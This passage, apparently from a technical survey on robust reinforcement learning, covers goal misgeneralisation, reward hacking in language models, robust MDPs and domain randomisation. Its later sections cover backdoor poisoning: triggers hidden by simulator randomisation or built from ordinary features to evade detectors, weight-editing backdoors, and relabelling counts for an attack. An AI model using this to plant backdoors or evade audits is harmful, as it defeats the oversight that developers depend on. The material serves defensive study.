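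An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal only roughly matches the right one in training. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

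Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. A policy counts as a case if it earns little reward in the new environment and the pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule with no goal does. In a simple grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the old goal position was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had only memorised a route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger tasks.

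The distinction matters because the two failures may need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. A better model should make the agent less likely to act incompetently, but if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal, a better model will help it reach that goal.

### Can anyone predict which goal a policy will learn?

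Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Twelve learned to find a single object, such as a red cross. The other 96 had a second stage of training, in all but a few cases with a different goal object. The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

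The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

The scores, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in the training had required consistent choices between objects.

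Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. The features that guide a policy therefore seem to depend on the details of the task and the network, so a designer can't rely on a general rule.

Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences. Brown and Young could predict many of these effects with a simple model of how preferences change during training, though only for small networks in artificial mazes.

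Language models fail in similar ways. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to favour option A over the correct answer, although every training example was accurate. This also changed their behaviour on kinds of data that weren't in the training set.

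*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can even destroy an ability outside the training tasks. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to act like a mixture of policies, each with its own behaviour on each kind of task. Reinforcement learning then favoured the policies that scored best on the training tasks, whatever they did elsewhere. In one test, two sets of questions differed only in a string of text at the start, yet training on either set reduced performance on the other to zero. The researchers built the model to fail this way, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

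More varied training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. But the designers have to know that the coin's position matters, and a little variation isn't always enough. In the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, where the goal was placed at random within a corner region, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

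*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested methods that automatically search for training levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. One example would be a level with the coin in an unusual place, where the agent runs past a coin it could easily have collected. These methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly generated levels, although they didn't always find the policy they were designed to find.

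## Can a policy be trained to withstand a range of environments?

A designer who can't predict how the world will change may still be able to say how far it could change. A robust MDP makes this part of the task. It replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, the range of environments against which the policy is meant to be safe. The best policy is the one that maximises

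min over environments P in the uncertainty set of V(π, P),

where V(π, P) is the value of policy π in environment P.

Suppose the vehicle's owner knows only that each fast step on dry road has between a 0.05 and a 0.20 chance of landing the vehicle in the ditch. Going fast is worth 13.79 if the chance is 0.05 and 7.14 if it is 0.20, while going slow is worth 10 either way. The robust choice is to go slow, because its worst case is better. Compared with going fast, the owner loses 3.79 by going slow if the chance is 0.05 and gains 2.86 if it is 0.20.

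### The robust Bellman equation

An imaginary adversary picks the environment after seeing the policy. If V gives the best guaranteed value of each state, then

V(s) = max over actions a of min over P in U(s, a) of ( r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ),

where U(s, a) contains the next-state probabilities that the adversary can choose after action a in state s. The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum. On the dry road, with V = 10, a slow step gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A fast step gives 2 + 0.9 × 0.80 × 10 = 9.2, because the adversary sets the risk to 0.20. Repeatedly improving a guess solves this equation too.

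The equation assumes rectangularity, which means the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions. Under SA-rectangularity, the adversary also chooses separately for each action. Under S-rectangularity, its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

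One example is a shop that orders stock each day. An SA-rectangular adversary can make demand low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little. An S-rectangular adversary must choose demand without seeing the order, which is more realistic because real customers don't know what the shop has ordered. It also leads to less cautious policies.

In a robust MDP, the policy sees the true state but its actions may have different consequences, whereas in a state-adversarial MDP the adversary falsifies observations without changing the true state. A policy in a robust MDP can still respond differently to dry road and ice, so with an SA-rectangular set, a single policy is again best in every state.

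### When a fixed policy is enough

Without SA-rectangularity, the best policy may have to randomize or use memory. Wang and colleagues show this with a small game in which an agent returns every second step to a junction with two exits. One exit leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a loss of 1, and the adversary decides which exit has the reward. The table gives the best guaranteed values at a discount factor of 0.9.

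| What the adversary can do | A best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Make both exits bad | Any | −4.74 |
| Choose the good exit afresh at each visit | Toss a coin every time | 0 |
| Choose the good exit once and for all | Try one at random, then keep to the good one | 3.84 |
| Choose once, but also make each exit good only some of the time | Toss a coin every time | 0 |

The first adversary is SA-rectangular and the others are S-rectangular. Memory helps only against the third, because the agent can discover a choice that the adversary can't change. The fourth makes each exit good half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn. A policy that always takes the same exit guarantees only −4.74 in every row.

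Wang and colleagues checked 36 combinations of policy and adversary, varying whether each side can use the full history, only the current state and time, or only the current state. In 31 of them, the robust Bellman equation gives the right value and a policy that is fixed over time is enough. In the other five, the policy can use more information than the adversary.

- With an SA-rectangular set, a fixed policy that picks one action in each state is always enough.
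- With an S-rectangular set that includes all mixtures of its members, a fixed policy is enough, but it may have to be random.
- If the set excludes some mixtures, a random policy may also need memory or a clock to do its best against an adversary that must keep to one choice.
- If the policy can't be random, memory or a clock may help whenever the policy has more information than the adversary, even if the set includes all mixtures.

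The ban on random policies matters in medicine, where assigning treatments at random may be illegal or unethical.

Against an adversary that must keep to one choice, the proposed policy explores for about 1/√(1 − γ) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then acts as if the estimates were correct. Its average loss per step goes to zero as γ approaches 1. But the proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. The vehicle can't get out of the ditch, so it can't safely learn about fast driving this way.

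### How to measure the size of a change

Designers usually define an uncertainty set as everything within some distance of the training environment. The choice of distance can reverse the robust decision.

Total variation distance measures how much probability moves, so raising the risk that a fast step ends in the ditch from 0.05 to 0.20 is a change of 0.15. If the designer allows changes of this size for every action, slow steps may also end in the ditch with probability 0.15, although they never did in training. The guaranteed value of going slow then drops to 4.26, while going fast still guarantees 7.14, so going fast becomes the robust choice.

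Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of P(s′) log(P(s′)/P₀(s′)) over all next states, where P₀ is the training environment. The same change to a fast step has a divergence of 0.14. The divergence is infinite if P allows a next state that P₀ rules out. A KL limit excludes such environments, so slow driving stays safe and remains the robust choice. On ice, where the risk of a fast step is already 0.20, a KL limit of 0.14 lets it rise to 0.43, while a total variation limit of 0.15 lets it rise only to 0.35.

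KL sets also make the adversary's problem easy to solve. The worst average value within a divergence of δ is

max over λ ≥ 0 of ( −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ ),

where E is the average over next states in the training environment. A search over all possible probabilities becomes a search for one number. The worst environment multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(−V/λ) and rescales. For a fast step on dry road, λ is about 6.4. The ditch, with a value of 0, keeps its weight of 0.05, while staying on the road, with a value of 10, drops from 0.95 to 0.20. The ditch then has a fifth of the total weight, which gives the risk of 0.20.

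Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the probability moves. If the ditch is two metres away, sending the vehicle there with probability 0.15 counts as 0.30, the same as moving every outcome by 30 cm. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, point out that Wasserstein sets can include outcomes that never appeared in the data. This helps if such outcomes could happen, but the designer must decide which states are close.

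### Learning in one environment for use in another

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning uses experience from the training environment to find a policy that is safe across a set of environments around it. The distance used to define this set affects how much experience is needed. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves new limits on this amount for KL sets and lists the best known limits for other distances. The learner can query a simulator for the result of any action in any state.

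The table applies these formulas to sets just large enough to raise the dry-road risk from 0.05 to 0.20, at a discount factor of 0.99. The formulas leave out constant factors and logarithms, so the figures show only the rough scale. Chi-squared is another distance that compares probabilities outcome by outcome.

| Distance | Size of the set | Samples needed, compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
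| Total variation | 0.15 | About one fifteenth |
| KL | 0.14 | 16 to 46 times as many |
| Chi-squared | 0.47 | 48 to 70 times as many |

The earlier upper limit for KL sets would have given a factor of 2,000. Learning with total variation sets needs less data than ordinary learning because the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability 0.15 at every step. Differences between states therefore build up over only about seven steps, compared with about 100 in the ordinary task.

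The learner also needs little data when the KL set is very large. Once δ reaches the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest transition probability, about 3 in the road example, the adversary can make the worst possible outcome of any action certain. The learner then only has to find out which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. But it chooses its policy as if every fast step were certain to end in the ditch.

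Real learners can rarely choose their starting state, so learning can be exponentially hard for them when important states are rare in training, as He and colleagues found. Earlier work avoided this problem by using total variation sets and assuming a state with no reward and no way out, such as the ditch. The worst change always makes that state more likely, so the learner doesn't have to prepare for other rare states.

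### Training over randomised simulators

In robotics, the usual approach is domain randomisation, which varies simulator settings such as friction, mass, delays, lighting or camera position during training. The learner maximises its average reward across these versions of the simulator, which doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst one.

Suppose each simulated trip has a fixed dry-road risk drawn uniformly between 0.05 and 0.15. Going fast is worth 10.73 on average, so the learner goes fast, although this is worth only 8.51 at the highest risk. If the designer extends the range to 0.20, the average falls to 9.75 and the learner goes slow, so the choice of range determines how the vehicle drives.

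*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the record of training with randomisation. In 2017, a detector trained only on randomised synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019, OpenAI automatically widened the ranges of randomisation as its policy improved, and a robot hand trained this way manipulated a real Rubik's Cube. Randomisation alone wasn't enough for a four-legged robot in 2018. The researchers first had to model its motors better, and then randomised what they were still unsure about.

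The most important setting to vary in training differs between tasks. *VLK* (2026) tested a humanoid's walking policy in simulation with changes in lighting and camera position. The policy succeeded 41% of the time when trained without visual randomisation, 48% with varied cameras, 87% with varied lighting and 90% with both. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), by contrast, camera position and table height were the most helpful settings to vary for robot arms, although varying every setting worked best.

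Wider training ranges don't always help. *AffordSim* (2026) varied the positions of objects in simulation and then had a real arm put a banana on a plate. In the real test, objects could be anywhere within a 10 cm range. The table shows results for the policy π0.5.

| Range of positions in training | Demonstrations | Success in 10 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10% |
| 10 cm | 300 | 30% |
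| 15 cm | 675 | 40% |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 50% |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 40% |

Increasing the range from 20 cm to 30 cm brought no further gain, despite more than twice as many demonstrations. The difference between 50% and 40% is a single trial, which is too small to show that 30 cm is worse. The number of demonstrations rose with the range in most rows, so the two effects are hard to separate.

There is also little theory to guide the choice of range. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known limits on how much performance is lost when policies trained with domain randomisation are used in the real world assume a finite number of actions. Most robots, however, can apply any force within their limits.

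### Training against an opponent that disturbs the dynamics

A learner can prepare for bad environments by giving them more weight in training. EPOpt, a 2017 method, trains on the simulators where the policy does worst. If the risks range from 0.05 to 0.15, going fast earns an average reward of 9.45 over the riskier half. Going slow earns more, so a vehicle trained on that half would go slow.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL, 2017) trains an opponent that pushes the robot to make it fail. *Keep on Going* (2025) compared this approach with random disturbances for training simulated humanoids, with the same limits on both kinds of disturbance. The policies trained against an opponent were more robust, because the opponent found weaknesses that random disturbances missed.

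A trained opponent may also learn faster than the robot and push so hard that training becomes unstable, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026). Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, write that a finite collection of simulators or learned disturbances can miss the worst environment in the full set, which may lie between those in the collection.

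The RAPO method uses the one-number form of the KL problem to avoid this. A network predicts the number for each situation, and the number controls how strongly training concentrates on bad outcomes. Training also gives more weight to simulators where the policy does badly. A cruder method would assume the worst of, say, ten sampled next states, which is far too cautious unless the KL limit is at least log 10, or about 2.3. RAPO performed better than earlier robust methods in the researchers' tests.

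Sinha and colleagues trained a learner to balance a pole on a moving cart. After each simulated step, the training algorithm replaced the next state with a nearby one that had a lower reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original state. The table shows how many steps the policies lasted, averaged over 1,000 trials of at most 400 steps each.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
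|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust policy did not perform visibly worse here, and it learned faster. But a loss in performance might not show, because both policies nearly always reached the 400-step limit in the original environment. Robustness may also conflict less with performance in pole balancing than in driving, because quick corrections help in all of the pole-balancing environments.

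### Adapting during use

A policy doesn't need a single compromise for all environments if it can identify which one it is in. Suppose the vehicle can measure the road's grip while driving slowly. It drives slowly for one step, then speeds up only if the grip is good. This is worth 1 + 0.9 × 13.79 = 13.41 on a good road and still 10 on a worn one. Caution now reduces the value on a good road by 0.38 instead of 3.79.

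Rapid motor adaptation, a method from 2021, uses varied simulators to train a network that estimates current conditions from the robot's recent movements. The policy then uses this estimate. He and Xu report that a real four-legged robot adapted within a fraction of a second. In 2024, a humanoid robot walked outdoors with a policy trained only in simulation. The policy used the robot's recent history in the same way, and its weights did not change.

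This works only if the change is detectable and the environment then stays the same for long enough. If the road is good during the slow step and worn afterwards, the adapting vehicle's value is 1 + 0.9 × 7.14 = 7.43, less than the 10 it would get by always driving slowly. An adversary that can change the environment at every step removes the advantage of memory on this road, as it does at the junction.

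Designers can also reduce the uncertainty before a policy is used by making the simulator more accurate. He and Xu describe RialTo, which scans a real scene, builds a simulated copy and trains a robot in it. Across eight tasks, RialTo's robustness was more than 67 percentage points higher than plain imitation's. But better images don't correct the simulator's mistakes about contact forces, and cloth remains especially hard to simulate.

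### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The robust choice does not depend on how likely each environment is. Suppose the dry-road risk will be either 0.05 or 0.20 for the whole trip. Driving slowly, the robust choice, does better on average only if the chance of the higher risk is above 57%. If that chance is 10%, driving fast averages 13.13 per trip. Driving slowly then averages 3.13 less, but avoids a loss of 2.86 on one trip in ten.

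That could still be sensible if a fall into the ditch injures someone and the reward doesn't reflect this. He and Xu conclude that caution helps when the target environment is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and otherwise lowers performance needlessly. An owner who has reliable probabilities for the environments can use them, but often nobody knows how likely a change is.

Researchers have tried several ways to make the adversary less extreme. In the shop example, S-rectangularity stops it from reacting to each order. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes one method that adds randomness to both players' choices, and another that trains against a group of about ten adversaries instead of only the worst. Researchers have also analysed robust MDPs with no fixed boundary, where the adversary can choose any environment but a penalty for distance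 from the training environment discourages extreme changes.

### What if the set omits the change that occurs?

The guarantee covers only the environments in the set. Suppose the road wears so badly that slow steps also end in the ditch, with probability 0.05, while the probability for fast steps is 0.20. Slow driving is then worth 6.90 instead of the guaranteed 10, and fast driving is slightly better at 7.14. Widening only the range for fast steps wouldn't have helped, because the designer assumed that slow driving was always safe.

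The states may also leave out information that affects what happens next. Wang and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, then moves to auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Competitors may now react to the program's past bids, so the next outcome no longer depends only on the current state. For such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest letting the adversary use the full history. This covers more kinds of change and keeps the robust Bellman equation valid, but the designer still has to specify how far each outcome can shift.

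The broadest test so far suggests that the published methods offer only partial protection. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared 17 robust algorithms with standard ones under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust algorithms did better on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it did well. An owner who expects worn tyres therefore can't choose a method by its stated purpose alone and has to test it with reduced grip.

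## Does a defence against one threat help against the others?

The same vehicle may face poisoned logs, a planted trigger, a faulty sensor and worn tyres, but researchers mostly study these threats separately. *ORVIT* (2025), for example, covers learning for changed environments and treats corrupted training data as a different problem. A few experiments have tested a defence against a threat it wasn't built for, but those on backdoors mostly used image classifiers. No published study seems to have trained a policy to resist false observations and then measured how easily it picks up a backdoor.

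### Image classifiers trained on altered inputs

Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that causes the classifier's largest error, then trains the classifier on the changed image. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) tested whether this also protects against backdoors. They added a small trigger patch to 5% of the training images, all from the class that the trigger was meant to produce, so the labels stayed correct.

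| Images | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Accuracy under small attacks, ordinary training | Accuracy under small attacks, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% | 0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 64.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.9% | 65.4% | 0.1% | 18.4% |

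Adversarial training protected the networks against small changes but made the backdoor much stronger. Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns and rely on conspicuous ones. A patch that always appears with the same label is conspicuous and predicts the label well. In its meta-review, NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, preferred this narrower finding about label-consistent triggers to the claim of a general trade-off.

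*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports the opposite result for poisoned images with false labels. The trigger always worked after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network got 2% of its training examples wrong when the data were clean and 7% when 5% of the examples were poisoned, as would be expected if it had learned almost none of the false labels.

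Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the kind of change used in training also matters. On CIFAR-10, training against pixel changes of up to 12/255 left a patch trigger working 100% of the time. Raising the limit to 16/255 nearly eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy fell to about 70%. Training against slight shifts in the positions of pixels, which distort the patch, cut the trigger's success rate to 3%, with 84% accuracy.

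Training against those shifts didn't work well when the trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image. Training against pixel changes of only 4/255 worked better, reducing that trigger's success rate from 98% to 5%. The images with patches had correct labels and the blended ones had false labels, which may explain part of the difference. Combining both kinds of training reduced the average success rate across seven attacks from 97% to 2%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94% to 82%.

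These results don't carry over directly to policies, because an attacker on a policy can also falsify rewards and outcomes. The nearest evidence on policies concerns techniques such as sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards network weights that still work well after small changes. Xu and Chen (2025) found that it helped two offline learners cope with corrupted data, in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues found that a technique of this kind strengthened backdoors in simulated robots. The two studies used different learners and attacks, so they suggest a trade-off but don't measure one.

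### Why a smooth policy can still obey a trigger

Smoothness training penalises a policy for changing its action when its observation changes slightly. Suppose this training limits the change in the vehicle's probability of going fast to 0.01 whenever no pixel changes by more than 1/255. A roadside sign can turn a black pixel white, which is 255 steps of that size. Even if the limit held at every step, it would allow the probability to change by up to 255 × 0.01 = 2.55. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the limit doesn't restrict how the policy responds to the sign.

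If the training data are poisoned, the penalty also applies around the triggered observations and encourages the policy to respond the same way to slightly altered copies of the trigger. This could help a printed sign work as a trigger in different lighting. This is an inference from how the penalty works. It fits the results of Weng and colleagues but needs to be tested on policies.

Requiring a policy to be smooth conflicts with a trigger so faint that it stays within the allowed change to an observation, because the policy would need to take different actions on nearly identical observations. Smoothness offers no such protection when the trigger comes from an opponent's moves, as Guo and Huang describe, because no observation is false. Schott and colleagues similarly consider methods that add noise suitable for smooth uncertainty but usually not for specific, abrupt attacks.

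### Data with several kinds of corruption

Researchers have made more direct comparisons for offline learners. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) added random noise to the states, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of the records. The noise made leading methods perform much worse, especially when it affected the states or next states. Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4% of its performance on average, partly because it doesn't use rewards or next states.

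*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared more methods. The table shows average scores for three simulated robots, with 30% of the states, actions or rewards randomly altered. Ye and colleagues designed the weighted method for false rewards and transitions. RIQL limits the influence of outliers and is meant to handle every kind of corruption. Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the last 20 steps and the total reward still to come, without estimating action values. Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) adds three protections to it.

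| What is corrupted | Behaviour cloning | Weighted method | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 26.2 | 8.2 | 22.7 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Actions | 25.0 | 47.4 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| Rewards | 28.7 | 51.3 | 60.4 | 52.3 | 59.0 |

The weighted method handled false actions and rewards fairly well but did worst of all with false states. In these datasets, each state is also the "next state" of the previous step, so one false state damages two records for a learner that estimates values from next states. Xu and colleagues say RIQL might have scored higher with longer training.

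One of RDT's protections gives each recorded action a weight of e^(−βδ²), where δ is the model's error in predicting the action and β sets how sharply the weight falls as the error grows. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.99 and an error of 2 gives 0.02. RDT also randomly drops parts of its internal representation during training, and later replaces actions or rewards that it predicts especially badly.

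The weighting would probably do little against a backdoor. If the poisoned records always pair the trigger with the same action, the model's errors on them are small once it has learned the association, so their weights are close to 1. Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

Resistance to random noise is also weak evidence of resistance to targeted poisoning. One study drew false rewards from the range −30 to 30 because offline learners hardly reacted to smaller random changes. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) uses a harder reward test for the same reason. Yet Ma, Sun and colleagues redirected a simulated vehicle with tiny, carefully chosen changes.

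### Corrupt data followed by disturbed use

Xu and colleagues also combined two threats. They corrupted 30% of the states, 30% of the actions and 30% of the rewards, so about two thirds of the steps had at least one false entry if the choices were independent. They then disturbed the trained policies' observations in simulated kitchen and robot-hand tasks.

RORL, a method built to withstand disturbed observations, failed on these tasks, and the researchers attribute its failure to the corrupted data. Decision Transformer and RIQL lost much of their performance as the disturbance grew, while RDT remained stable, so RDT's protections against bad data also helped with false observations. The strongest disturbance was the worst of 50 random ones, judged by its effect on a different policy, so an adversary trained against RDT itself might do more damage.

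*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) studies policies trained on plenty of data from one environment and only a little from the environment where they will be used. Earlier methods dealt with this mismatch during training, but their policies could still be very fragile if the environment changed again during use. The paper's method, DROCO, also protects against the later change and outperformed the earlier methods. The paper doesn't address deliberate poisoning.

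Adversarial training can work against poisoning when the false data reach the policy as input. An in-context learner is a network that learns a new task from the rewards and observations it receives, without changing its weights. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains one against a population of attackers that falsify its rewards. The learner also resisted other reward attacks, but the guarantee covers only attackers with the same limit on how much they can change the rewards as those in training.

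Certificates against poisoning don't cover combined threats either. Liu and colleagues measure reward in a clean environment, so their guarantee doesn't apply if a sensor fails later.

### Caution can make poisoning easier

The driving example shows how preparing for a harsher environment interacts with poisoned data. Suppose the log has 1,000 fast steps on each surface, with 50 falls into the ditch on dry road and 200 on ice. To allow for future wear, the owner adds 0.05 to the estimated risk of every fast step. The vehicle then drives slowly once the recorded risk passes about 0.061, rather than 0.111.

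| Attacker's aim | Records to relabel without the margin | Records to relabel with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Make the vehicle speed on ice | 89 | 139 |
| Make the vehicle drive slowly on dry road | 62 | 12 |

The margin makes it harder to make a dangerous action look safe, but easier to make a safe action look too dangerous. These figures follow from the example's numbers and aren't experimental results, but any learner that plans for an environment worse than the one in its data could have the same weakness.

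### Randomised simulators as cover

Domain randomisation, which helps policies cope with new conditions, can also make the Daze attack harder to detect. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* gives the example of a real depth camera that returned zeros for part of the image when a bright object was in view. An honest simulator might reproduce this fault, and a trigger could be mistaken for another such fault. Robot developers may also run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, which makes it hard to inspect them all.

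Clean performance may not reveal the attack either. In the Atari game Frogger, policies poisoned with Daze averaged 480 points, compared with 380 for unpoisoned ones. The paper suggests that Daze's random actions may work like ordinary robustness training. But the scores varied by about 90 points, and in Pacman the Daze policies scored slightly lower than unpoisoned ones, so the improvement may be due to chance.

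A developer's own randomisation disturbs actions regardless of what the policy chose. In Daze, random actions follow an image containing the trigger only if the policy doesn't take the target action. A defender could look for this pattern, but would have to search many combinations of image features and actions without raising too many false alarms. The paper leaves such a test to future work and doesn't examine whether a developer's own randomisation would weaken the backdoor.

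### When an alarm for unfamiliar inputs works

A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares each observation with a record of clean ones, so it can catch a trigger that looks unlike anything in normal operation if the record is trustworthy. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis note that triggers are outliers by definition, since they shouldn't occur without the attacker. But an attacker can build a trigger from ordinary conditions that rarely occur together. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) was an early demonstration that such triggers are easy to plant.

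Suppose 20 roadside features, such as a red car or an open gate, each appear on one trip in ten, independently of each other. The trigger is a particular set of three, which all appear on the same trip once in 1,000 trips. An alarm that checked each feature separately would detect nothing unusual. An alarm that flagged any set of three would go off on about a third of normal trips, because there are 1,140 possible sets.

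A trigger can also be spread over time. Yu and colleagues distinguish instant triggers from sequential ones, such as a particular series of actions over four steps. Each step may look normal, so an alarm has to be based on the whole sequence.

Schott and colleagues explain that a network with memory is less affected by a single false observation and can notice when the environment starts behaving differently. But the same memory could let a backdoored policy recognise a sequential trigger, which complicates the use of memory as a defence.

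Distribution shift also causes false alarms. An alarm based only on unfamiliarity can't distinguish the first snow of winter from a trigger. The owner can add snow, glare and faulty readings to the clean record, but widening the range of normal observations makes it easier for a trigger to go undetected.

### What each evaluation can reveal

A search for triggers needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, used a different rule for each task. For a simulated four-legged robot, a sequence had to reduce the reward far more than random sequences did. For a humanoid, it had to cause a fall. A backdoor that did some other kind of harm could go unnoticed.

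A search for triggers can also find ones that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies these "natural backdoors" in image classifiers. Adversarial training reduced them but didn't reliably remove them. One pattern still worked 60% of the time on a network trained to resist fairly strong attacks.

An audit of the training data won't catch every backdoor, because an attacker can plant one without touching the data. Vyas and colleagues did this by editing a policy's weights after clean training.

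No published study seems to have run all five evaluations below on the same policies, so the table combines experimental results with inferences from how each evaluation works.

| Evaluation | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test | Poor performance in ordinary use, including some effects of poisoning | Backdoors, and bad actions in states the test doesn't reach |
| Worst-case input test | Actions that change when observations change slightly | Triggers outside the allowed range, and actions that are wrong whatever the policy observes |
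| Tests in altered environments | Failures under the changes tested, and wrong goals that looked right in training | Other changes, and backdoors whose trigger doesn't appear |
| Data audit | Impossible rewards, contradictory records and differences from a separate log | Plausible false records, accurate records of a hostile opponent, and tampering with code or weights |
| Trigger search | Inputs or opponents' moves that cause a specified failure | Triggers outside the search, delayed harm, and whether anyone planted the weakness |
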